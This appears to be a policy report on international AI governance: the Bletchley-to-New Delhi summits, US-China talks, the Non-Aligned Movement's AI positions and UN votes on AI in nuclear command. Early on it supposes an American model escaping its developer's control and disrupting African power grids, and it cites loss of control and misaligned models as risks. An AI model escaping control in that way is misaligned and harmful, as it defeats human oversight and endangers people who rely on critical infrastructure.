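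Developers could also avoid a limit by moving their training abroad. Chinese companies already rent computing power in overseas data centres, and in November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to restrict this, according to AsiaOne. A limit that applied only in America and China would give both countries' developers a reason to train models in the Gulf or South-East Asia.

Washington imposed its November rule without a vote by the countries that host the data centres. The United States and China might need other states to comply and still not let them help write the terms. Host governments would have more say if enforcement required their police and inspectors, because American officials cannot tell from an export licence alone what a computer in Malaysia is doing.

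A deal between two powers may also ignore harm elsewhere. Under the September texts, the United States and China would alert each other to incidents but would not have to warn anyone else. If an American model escaped its developer's control and began to disrupt power grids in Africa, Washington could tell Beijing without telling the African governments. The two powers are even less likely to discuss the loss of jobs and tax revenue that Leicht fears, since the companies that gain from it are mostly in their own countries.

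Nuclear arms control combined bilateral agreements with a broad treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union limited and later cut their arsenals mainly through treaties with each other. They also set up a hotline in 1963, and some people compare the new AI channel to it. To keep other countries from building bombs, they needed the wider Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. The two superpowers wrote much of the draft, so broad membership did not bring equal influence. But the broad treaty has lasted longer. It was extended indefinitely in 1995, while New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

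AI would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons in one respect. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track, but once a developer has released a model, anyone with enough computing power can copy and run it. A wide treaty on AI would have to stop a dangerous model before its release, and for now that depends mostly on the United States and China, where developers train such models.

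## Whether the AI summits lost their focus on safety as they grew

The United States, China, leading AI developers and a growing number of developing countries have attended the AI summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. In New Delhi in February 2026, 87 countries endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". People who prefer small groups can cite this as evidence that a forum loses its focus when it admits more members. If they are right, that counts against the UN and any large non-aligned bloc as forums for AI governance.

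But the hosts, the American government and the technology also changed in those years, so the number of members may not be the cause. In the table below, the signatory counts for Seoul and Paris come from EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*. The count for New Delhi comes from the copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade.

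| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Britain | South Korea, with Britain | France, with India | India |
| Choice of guests | Short list drawn up by Britain | Mostly the Bletchley countries | Wide invitation | Wide invitation |
| States present | 28 and the EU | About the same | People from over 100 countries | Over 100 delegations, including international organisations |
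| States signing | 28 and the EU | 27 and the EU | 58 | 87 and the EU |
| Notable refusals | None | China | United States, Britain | None among the main AI powers |
| Dangerous capabilities | Warning of catastrophic harm; a smaller group plans tests before release | 16 companies promise to set risk limits | No new commitment | Voluntary sharing of security tools |
| Access and development | £80 million programme, mainly for Africa | "Inclusivity" becomes one of three themes | Promise to narrow digital divides; fund for public-interest AI | Main subject of the declaration |

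### Whom Britain invited to Bletchley

Britain invited China although some of its allies and politicians objected. Japan, which chaired the G7 that year, disagreed with Britain about the invitation, according to *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from the governing party, wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak asking him to reconsider. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023).

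Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy" on AI's risks without one of the world's leaders in the technology, The Independent reported. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, distinguished safety from technical progress. He said Britain would share its innovations only with allies, but the summit was about "ensuring the safety of our species", according to City AM's *UK minister*.

In practice, Britain divided the meeting. China endorsed the declaration on the first day. On the second, Britain published a list of "like-minded" participants that left China out, although China said it had attended a ministerial meeting that day, according to Reuters' *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023). The like-minded group produced the summit's most practical result, a plan for governments to test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries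 and the EU as participants, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Singapore was the only NAM member among those countries, although ten NAM members had endorsed the declaration the day before.

Britain's reasons for choosing particular developing countries are less clear, because its published guest list gives only their names. Some of the reasons are easy to guess. India chaired the G20 and Brazil was next, Indonesia and Nigeria have very large populations, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were investing heavily in AI. Kenya and Rwanda had ministers who publicly supported AI for Development, a British aid programme announced alongside the summit. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'* pointed out that these two and Nigeria were the only African countries to endorse the declaration.

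Critics still found the invitation list too short. A commentary published by the London School of Economics objected that Sunak called the summit global but invited only a few countries, while China was already discussing AI rules with developing countries. Before the summit, the research group GovAI had argued in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that people underrated the reasons for inviting developing countries.

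### What Bletchley and Seoul produced

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most worried about hacking and biotechnology. They promised to build shared evidence about the risks and base national policies on it, but they set no limits on what anyone could develop.

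They postponed the harder questions. According to UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants discussed several stricter policies and agreed to return to them in South Korea and France:

- turning companies' voluntary promises into law
- treating a model as dangerous until its developer has proved it safe
- letting governments test models early in training
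- requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure

None of these became a joint rule at a later summit. Ministers in Seoul promised to work on thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit, but governments adopted none there.

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced one at the same time. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to connect such institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Before the Paris summit, Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* described the institutes and their network as central to a new process that the summit would either confirm or weaken.

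The British and American institutes survived, but both they and the international network of institutes dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A new name does not necessarily mean different work, and the British institute still tests advanced models. Kenya and Singapore were the network's only founding members from the NAM, and it remained a small group of testing institutes even as the summits grew.

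At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies before the Paris summit. They included the main American developers, China's Zhipu AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each would define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that point.

This is the closest any summit has come to a limit on frontier AI, but each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether a model has reached it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have published policies, but several companies missed the deadline. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice now calls for similar documents from developers that sign it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the companies still had no shared risk limits in November 2026.

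Governments at the Bletchley summit asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead a scientific report on frontier AI, now called the International AI Safety Report, with advisers from the participating countries. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The report has kept to its original subject, perhaps because scientists write it and summit hosts can't change its subject. In March 2026 Bengio also became co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, which covers many of the same topics for a wider group of governments.

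Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credited these early results to the summits' unusual format, regular schedule and success in getting promises from both governments and companies. They wanted a more formal structure in place of improvised meetings. The series still has no permanent staff to remind a new host of what the previous host left unfinished.

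### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to jobs, innovation, public-interest AI and the environment. The closing statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, included safety among several qualities it called for but added no promise about dangerous capabilities. China signed it, as did India, which had co-chaired the summit.

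The United States declined to sign the text. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier and had already revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. His vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, criticised European rules on technology companies, and cautioned governments against partnerships with authoritarian states. He was unlikely to support a text that called for more international governance and had China's backing.

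Britain gave almost the opposite reason. A government spokesman said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Officials denied that they were following Washington. The complaint was consistent with the institute's new name, announced a few days later, but it also suited a government that wanted good relations with Trump.

The summits' main subject therefore changed under a G7 host, a year before a developing country held one. The change arguably started in Seoul, where the organisers added innovation and inclusivity to safety as official themes, even though slightly fewer countries signed than at Bletchley.

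### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

The Indian summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026 and was open to the public, with more than half a million visitors by the organisers' count. Its declaration has seven headings, which India called chakras. Most of them introduce a voluntary project:

| Heading | Project |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on access to basic AI resources |
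| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful AI uses for other countries to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared library of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers, and a workforce guide |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI, and an infrastructure guide |

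Governments only "take note" of several of these projects. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of about two pages, and governments promise in the preamble to respect national sovereignty. In the security passage, they recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" and call for a better understanding of "potential security aspects", but do not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control.

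The wording of the New Delhi declaration, including its omission of the risks, was settled before most delegations arrived. A revised draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost word for word the final text.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations had signed the text when the summit closed. The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. It includes the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Few texts have the support of all seven. Their shared support is an achievement for Indian diplomacy and also a sign of how little the text demands.

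The summit was less representative of the Global South than its location suggests. The embassy's list includes 12 of Africa's 54 countries, four times as many as at Bletchley, but not Nigeria or South Africa.

*Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (Narayanan and Danish, 2026) praises the summit as a "defining global inflection point" because developing countries' needs shaped the main text instead of appearing as an afterthought. The paper is a policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, but it gives Narayanan and Danish's own views, not those of the member governments. It also says future sessions of the UN's Global Dialogue should take place in the South, where visas and travel would exclude fewer people.

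Even so, Narayanan and Danish describe the declaration's language as aspirational and want governments to go beyond "the symbolism" of the location. They ask for money and technical help so that poorer countries can take part properly. António Guterres used the summit to call for a $3 billion global fund for AI, but the declaration contains no funding pledge. By the standard its supporters would choose, the New Delhi summit changed the agenda but has yet to deliver much of what is on it.

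The companies' promises also changed. In Seoul they had agreed to stop if a model became too dangerous. In New Delhi they agreed to publish findings on how people use AI and, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, to help build tests for languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Better tests in Hindi or Swahili could also improve safety, since safeguards that work in English sometimes fail in languages with less training data. But these tests would not establish when a company should stop training a model.

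People who wanted more on safety argued for it at a side session, which Digital Watch recorded in its *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Eileen Donahoe, a former US envoy for digital freedom, said that companies were deploying AI with minimal guardrails and that existing methods of managing risk were fragmented or not binding enough. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, called the race between leading laboratories the greatest danger and asked for a slowdown. The declaration contains nothing that addresses these criticisms, though they were about AI governance in general.

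Two ministers from NAM countries spoke at the same session, and neither sounded as if their government had joined the summits to shift the focus from safety to development. Josephine Teo of Singapore compared AI with aviation, where regulators set the distance between aircraft on a runway only after much research and simulation, and wanted AI standards to be based on similar testing. Gobind Singh Deo of Malaysia said that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them.

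### Why the subject changed

New participants do not seem to have pushed safety off the agenda, since the original ones should have resisted that. Instead, 26 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophe in 2023, accepted the 2026 New Delhi text, which does not contain the word "risk". The exceptions were Nigeria and Türkiye. The mix of countries also changed less than their number. The NAM's share rose only from 36 per cent at Bletchley to 41 per cent in New Delhi (36 of 87 countries), and many of the others who joined were European.

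The number of governments may still have had some effect. It is easier for 87 governments to agree on a text that commits them to little, and the practical work at Bletchley took place in a group of 11. This explains why a large summit's promises are vague, but it doesn't explain why they are about access instead of danger, since the Bletchley Declaration was also vague and was about danger.

The hosts' priorities fit the timing better. Britain wanted to be known for AI safety, France wanted to show that Europe could compete, and India wanted wider access to the technology. Each host chose the title, the themes and the guests, and controlled the drafting. France picked its broad agenda in 2024, before the American election, so the change of government in Washington cannot have caused that choice.

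The United States probably did make it harder to return safety to the summits' agenda. It refused to sign a text in Paris that called for more governance, and a year later it signed one in New Delhi that stressed sovereignty and voluntary measures. If the Indian government wanted the American signature, it had good reason to avoid language that Vance had attacked. The order of events fits this explanation but does not prove that American diplomats asked for safety to be left out.

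Competition for investment also drew attention away from safety. Around the time of the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of AI investment in France, and the Indian government also advertised large commitments from companies. A host courting AI investors will be reluctant to spend the summit warning that AI might escape human control. The effect of this competition is hard to separate from that of the hosts' broader priorities, though, since attracting investment was one of them.

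A later meeting in Paris helps test these explanations. On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, outside the summit series. The resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) names loss of control and misaligned models as risks. Developers promised a way to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. All participants also promised to work on common evaluations and on warning each other of serious incidents.

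The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text was weak.

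Macron had also hosted the 2025 summit that moved away from safety, so France produced both kinds of text under the same president. By the time of the second, concern about frontier models had grown, and the group was much smaller. Supporters of small groups can fairly count the result as a success. But two of the nine governments, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, belong to the NAM, and the governments with the most power over frontier developers stayed out. The Paris group gained its focus by going ahead without the countries that disagreed rather than by excluding poor ones.

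### Geneva in 2027 and a later summit in Japan

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025, is leading the preparations. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can take part in events before the summit.

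The word "safe" has returned, but the two priorities are broad enough to cover almost anything. The Swiss government puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will have no influence over the agenda (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026).

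Japan also wants to host a summit but has not set a date. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the New Delhi meeting that Japan intended to host one "at the earliest opportunity". Her message, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2026), was mostly about building AI industries with developing countries. In November she repeated the offer at Macron's meeting, this time while warning of cyberattacks and loss of control, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), a Jiji Press report.

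## What the Non-Aligned Movement has said on AI and how far it can act

The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) can take positions on AI without an invitation from a summit host, and its members have adopted several brief ones since January 2024. Their positions on civilian AI use phrases that the United States and the G7 had already made familiar, while those on military AI adapt demands that members have made about nuclear technology for decades.

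### Civilian AI in the Kampala texts

The Non-Aligned Movement's *Final Document* (2024), which leaders adopted in Kampala in January of that year, covers civilian AI in paragraph 1201, which is two sentences long. The leaders recognised that "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI could speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health and other matters. They also called for rules on AI "in line with their respective national policies" and with international frameworks, to support both innovation and safe systems.

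The paragraph does not name a danger, choose a forum for negotiations or assign the movement any task. Its main phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy", probably came from elsewhere. President Biden's executive order on AI and the G7's Hiroshima principles had both used it in October 2023, and it appeared in the title of the US-led General Assembly resolution two months after Kampala. The shared wording at least made it easy for NAM members to support that resolution.

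Other parts of the document could matter more to a government that wants to bargain over AI. The leaders asked for new technology on "preferential and concessional terms" and objected to discriminatory practices that keep developing countries from using it. They also suggested that states look for ways to hold companies, "including platforms", accountable when their business has effects across borders. They were probably thinking of social media, but the wording also fits AI developers. And they condemned "unilateral coercive measures", the movement's term for sanctions imposed without UN approval. A member could use these passages to argue against American limits on chip exports without asking for new text, although the US government would deny that export controls are sanctions.

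The Non-Aligned Movement's *Kampala Declaration* (2025), which came out of a meeting of members' foreign ministers in October 2025, makes 37 points and does not mention AI. The nearest points are about terrorists' misuse of emerging technologies and the security of information technology. The ministers wanted the UN to adopt any binding rules on information technology security by consensus. If the movement took the same view of AI, the United States or China could block a rule meant for its own developers.

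The NAM had not necessarily dropped the subject, because the ministers also adopted a longer Final Document. It repeats the movement's traditional position on Western Sahara, according to AL24 News' *NAM Reaffirms Support for Sahrawi Right to Self-Determination*. The ministers probably kept the paragraph on AI in it too, since NAM meetings usually reaffirm earlier positions. But ministers use a short declaration for what they most want others to notice, and they left AI out of this one a week after the movement's statement in New York had devoted three paragraphs to it.

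### Nuclear language applied to AI

Uganda's deputy ambassador to the UN, Godfrey Kwoba, delivered that statement to the General Assembly's First Committee on 8 October for the Non-Aligned Movement (2025). Most of its 73 paragraphs are about nuclear weapons and wars in the Middle East.

In the first paragraph on AI, members expressed "grave concerns" about any attempt to build AI into nuclear command, control or communications, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and order a launch. In another, they asked that talks on military AI take place in the UN's disarmament bodies, with every state on an equal footing. They had already submitted a working paper to one of these bodies, the UN Disarmament Commission, which was discussing emerging technology. In the last paragraph, members set out a right to peaceful AI and asked for equipment, training and knowledge.

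Much of this resembles what the same statement has to say about nuclear technology:

| Subject | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | An "inalienable right of each State" | An "inalienable right of Member States" |
| Controls | Non-proliferation policies "should not undermine" the right | Measures on military AI "should not undermine" the right |
| Form of agreement | "Universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory" | "Holistic, transparent, inclusive and non-discriminatory" |
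| Help for developing countries | Access to material, equipment and technology | Transfer of technology, equipment and knowledge |
| Duties of the leading powers | Report on their warheads and eliminate them by set dates | Obey existing international law |
| Inspection | Inspectors check civilian facilities, and disarmament is verifiable | Not mentioned |

In the statement, members used similar language about biological agents, chemicals, space technology and 3D printing, which can produce guns. Their standard position on any technology with both civilian and military uses is to restrain the weapons, keep peaceful uses open to everyone and negotiate at the UN.

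Experience with export controls helps explain this. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries formed a group to restrict nuclear exports. In the 2025 statement, members still complained of "undue restrictions" on what developing countries could buy. Governments that remember this may suspect that limits on AI chips or models, whatever their stated purpose, will also protect the countries that already have them.

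The phrase "inalienable right", which the NAM applies to AI, comes from Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the right depends on a country's promise to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. AI has no such treaty, so the NAM is claiming the right before countries have agreed on any corresponding duties.

The distinction between peaceful and military use also works poorly for AI. Nuclear inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted material from a power station to a bomb. Even that is difficult, because the NAM claims a right to the "full national nuclear fuel cycle", which includes enriching uranium. A frontier model can become dangerous without any diversion, because its developer may train it for peaceful purposes and then lose control of it. A government that wanted to protect a reckless training run could truthfully call it peaceful and cite the NAM's wording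 in its defence.

In the statement, however, members supported watching for new types of weapons of mass destruction and "triggering international action as required". If AI helped someone invent such a weapon, the NAM's existing position would support action against the weapon, though not against the AI model.

Uganda raised the use of AI in nuclear command again on 27 April 2026, at a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its statement for the Non-Aligned Movement (2026) called the risks "compounded and significant" and asked for "full and effective human control" over nuclear weapons until countries eliminate them. The October text had expressed concern about this use of AI but included no safeguard.

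This time Uganda spoke only for the NAM members that belong to the treaty, which India and Pakistan have never joined. Uganda criticised the "nuclear weapon states", which in the treaty means only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, so none of the countries it spoke for had to change its own conduct.

### How the members agree on a text

The April statement is inconsistent about New START, the arms treaty between the United States and Russia. The members noted that the treaty had expired in February, then called for its "full and effective implementation". They had made the same demand in October, when the treaty was still in force, and apparently kept that sentence when they updated the other one.

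This follows from how the NAM works. It has no permanent secretariat, so the chair country's own diplomats have to produce long documents, and the safest starting point is the wording members accepted last time. The Coordinating Bureau in New York does much of the negotiating. A meeting of senior officials then divides the draft between a political committee and an economic and social committee, as the Non-Aligned Movement's *Provisional Agenda* (2025) for the October meeting shows. Ministers adopt the result, and in a summit year the leaders adopt it again.

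The last stages leave little time for changes. In January 2024 the ministers finished the day before the leaders' summit opened, according to the United Nations' *Ministerial Meeting of the 19th Summit of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)* (2024). In *NAM ministers to adopt outcomes today, 103 states present*, Uganda's Daily Monitor counted 103 states at that stage. Even if all 103 were members, at least 17 other members were absent. A government that wants new wording on AI therefore has to raise it in New York months earlier.

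It also has to decide where the wording belongs. The 2024 document covers civilian AI in its chapter on development, social and human rights issues, next to internet access and the media, while disarmament is in the chapter on global issues. The two committees probably divide AI in the same way, so each could reasonably leave the dangers of frontier AI to the other. The Bureau's working groups don't solve this, because the Non-Aligned Movement's 2024 list has groups on disarmament, human rights, legal matters, peacekeeping, UN reform, the Security Council and information, but none on technology.

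Once a passage is in the document, it tends to stay. The section that covers AI still congratulates Venezuela on hosting a meeting of information ministers in July 2008. Keeping old text spares members from renegotiating the same points every three years, and it lets a foreign ministry with a small staff look up the agreed position. The AI paragraph will probably stay too, but leaders wrote it before the UN agreed on the Global Digital Compact or created its Scientific Panel on AI, and before developers built any of today's frontier models.

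Decisions can go unfinished for years. In 2024 the leaders asked the Bureau to start a contact group on humanitarian affairs that they had decided on in 2006. They also looked forward to discussing guidelines on working methods that had been circulating since 2017. Once the chair changes, nobody is responsible for following up on earlier summits' decisions.

The length of the documents is one of these unfinished problems. In January 2024 the leaders told their delegations in New York to set up a working group, open to every member, to produce a shorter Final Document. Evidently nobody did, because in October 2025 the ministers called for the "immediate establishment" of a group with the same task. A shorter document would make it easier to see what the members want on AI, although the AI paragraph would compete for space with subjects they care about more. Members also bring their own disputes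 to these meetings. According to *Pakistan participates in the 19th Mid-Term Ministerial Meeting of the Non-Aligned Movement* (2025), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Pakistan used the October 2025 meeting to raise Jammu and Kashmir, which it disputes with India.

The movement is far more productive on disarmament than on AI, because it has an established disarmament working group and decades of agreed text. It submitted nine updated working papers to the treaty conference in April 2026. In October 2025 it presented seven draft resolutions of its own in the First Committee, none of them about AI. One was on the Indian Ocean as a zone of peace, an idea from 1971.

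### Votes on AI in nuclear command

Six countries that are not NAM members submitted the draft resolution on AI in nuclear command, eight days after the NAM's October statement. They were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. The UN lists the draft under the same title as the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Mexico are NAM observers, and Bolivia, a full member, joined as an additional sponsor.

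Like the NAM, the resolution holds that eliminating nuclear weapons is the "only absolute guarantee" against their use, but it goes further than the NAM's own texts. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, the resolution demands that humans keep control of nuclear command systems and urges the nuclear powers to publish national policies affirming this. It also puts the subject back on the First Committee's agenda for 2026.

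The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on AI and nuclear weapons on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Of the three NAM members that have nuclear weapons, North Korea voted against it, and India and Pakistan abstained. According to RSIS, Pakistan objected that the resolution covered too few of the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and that it ignored differences in how nuclear powers run their command systems and in what they disclose.

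Less than two months earlier, the NAM, with all three as members, had expressed "grave concerns" about any such use of AI. That statement did not require them to do anything, but the resolution asked for a published policy, which was apparently more than they would accept. The six sponsors needed only a majority to pass it. If the NAM had submitted the same resolution in its own name, it would probably have needed to persuade India and Pakistan first, and might have had to drop the request to publish policies.

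More general resolutions on military AI divide the members less. In November 2025 the First Committee approved one by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The year before, North Korea was the only NAM member to vote against an earlier version, while Belarus and Ethiopia abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Most members will support a resolution that encourages discussion, so the movement can add to a large majority without being well organised, but getting all of them to accept an obligation is much harder.

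### What five members said in September 2026

Civilian AI divides the members in other ways. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the main passages from governments' yearly speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026 and from a Security Council meeting on AI that month. At the time, some governments and developers wanted to slow down, or "pace", the development of frontier AI.

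Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took calls to slow AI development seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He meant that a few countries or companies should not end up controlling access to AI, which is close to the NAM's old complaint about nuclear exports. Because he set a condition rather than refusing, Pakistan might accept a slowdown that came with guaranteed access.

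Nigeria was much less willing. Vice-President Kashim Shettima, reading President Bola Tinubu's speech, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that AI could help wage war but pointed to what it could do for health care, education and farming. Nigeria had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm in 2023, but that evidently did not commit it to putting the dangers of AI first.

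Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was more concerned with who writes the rules. She argued that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Her argument applies equally to strict and loose rules. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, warned of an "artificial intelligence divide" and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

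India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and strategy for using them. India has perhaps the best chance of any NAM member of building advanced models at home. Its position resembles the movement's claim to a full nuclear fuel cycle, since both concern making a technology rather than only buying it. Jaishankar promised that AI would be part of India's work with the Global South, which could make India a supplier to other members as well as their ally in negotiations.

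These are short extracts from long speeches, and a government may care about risks that its leader did not mention. Still, the extracts show different priorities. Bangladesh needs affordable access, while India wants to be free to build. Pakistan could accept a slower pace if certain conditions were met, and Nigeria objects to making fear of AI the starting point. All five governments would accept a sentence in favour of "inclusive" AI, but it would give no guidance on how to handle a dangerous model.

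### Wording that all the members could accept

The table compares possible demands with the NAM's statements and the five speeches. The last column is a judgement based on what these governments have said and how they have voted.

| Possible demand | Existing support | Members likely to object |
|---|---|---|
| Every state helps to write the rules | 2025 statement; Barbados | None of the five |
| Every state may build and use peaceful AI | 2025 statement; India | None of the five |
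| Developing countries get technology, training and affordable access | 2025 statement; Bangladesh | None of the five |
| Humans keep control of nuclear weapons | 2026 statement | India, Pakistan and North Korea, if they had to publish their policies |
| Developers slow down frontier AI | Pakistan, on conditions | Nigeria, and probably India |
| Inspectors check developers and data centres | None | India and the Gulf states, if the inspections applied to them |

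The first three demands would give the movement a position on fairness, but to take a position on danger it would have to overcome the objections to the last three. One way to do this, based on the NAM's nuclear diplomacy, is to put the duties on the countries that already have the technology. Members could agree that any state whose companies develop frontier AI must let independent experts test the systems, warn all other states of serious accidents, and make sure that people can shut the systems down. They could add that no safety rule may cut developing countries off from ordinary uses of AI.

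Pakistan's condition and Barbados's demand would both fit into such a text. Nigeria could support it as a demand on foreign companies that leaves Nigerian hospitals and schools free to use AI. India might hesitate, because its own companies could one day reach the frontier and face the same duties. The NAM's loose rule of consensus would in principle let it go ahead without India, but a text on AI that its most technically advanced large member rejected would have much less influence.

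The weakness of this approach is that most members would be asking others to make sacrifices. They have done so on nuclear disarmament for decades, and in October 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement described the result as an "alarming impasse". A better offer would include a promise from the members, such as accepting the same tests for any model above an agreed level of capability. Both sides would then have obligations, as in the nuclear bargain. The promise would have little effect on most members today, since they have no frontier developers. But it would be the first part of the movement's position on AI that could one day constrain an Indian or Emirati company, so it would be the hardest part to negotiate.

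The NAM could do little by itself to carry out either version. Its leaders have promised solidarity with any member that suffers harm, including economic harm, through "political, moral, material and other forms of assistance". That could cover a country whose hospitals lost access to a foreign AI model. But the movement has no computers to lend, so individual members would have to provide any practical help.

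### What Uzbekistan could change from 2027

Uzbekistan will host the next summit and chair the NAM from 2027 to 2029, the first Central Asian country to do so. At the summit, leaders will have their first chance since Kampala to rewrite the paragraph on AI.

A chair cannot commit the other members to anything, but it speaks for the movement and can call meetings of ministers on particular subjects. Azerbaijan, which held the chair before Uganda, convened the members' ministers for labour, education, health and communication technologies. Uzbekistan could do the same for ministers in charge of AI. It could also ask the Coordinating Bureau to create a working group on AI, which the 2024 document allows when members think one necessary. Such a group could deal with civilian and military AI together, and so cover frontier models, which the current split between two committees leaves out. If Uzbekistan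 also set up the group on shorter documents, busy diplomats might read the NAM's position on AI.

The UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact and the Scientific Panel in the session that begins that September. NAM members could use these meetings to ask for the Panel to regain the early-warning role that negotiators removed from the Compact in 2024. This would benefit countries that build no frontier models, since they are the least likely to hear of a danger from the developers. Uzbekistan would need the G77's cooperation on digital policy, probably through the committee that already links the G77 and NAM.

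Nothing in the October 2025 declaration suggests that AI is a priority for the summit. The Non-Aligned Movement's ministers expected the summit to cover "a wide range of issues from regional security to social and economic development". That could include AI, but a member would have to propose the new wording to the Bureau before the old paragraph is copied into the next draft.

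## Whether other Southern and regional groupings have done more

The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) has no staff of its own, no money for computers and no working group on technology. Most of its members also belong to groupings that have at least one of these. The African Union, for example, has a permanent commission, and China has promised to support the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026. Any of these groupings might do what the NAM does not, but so far they have mostly produced principles, training offers and requests for money.

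### What the G77 asked of the Global Dialogue

The G77 works on AI mainly through UN negotiations. At the first informal consultations on how to run the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on 13 January 2026, the Group of 77 and China (2026) asked for a "strong intergovernmental foundation" and said this should influence the Dialogue's format, location and participants.

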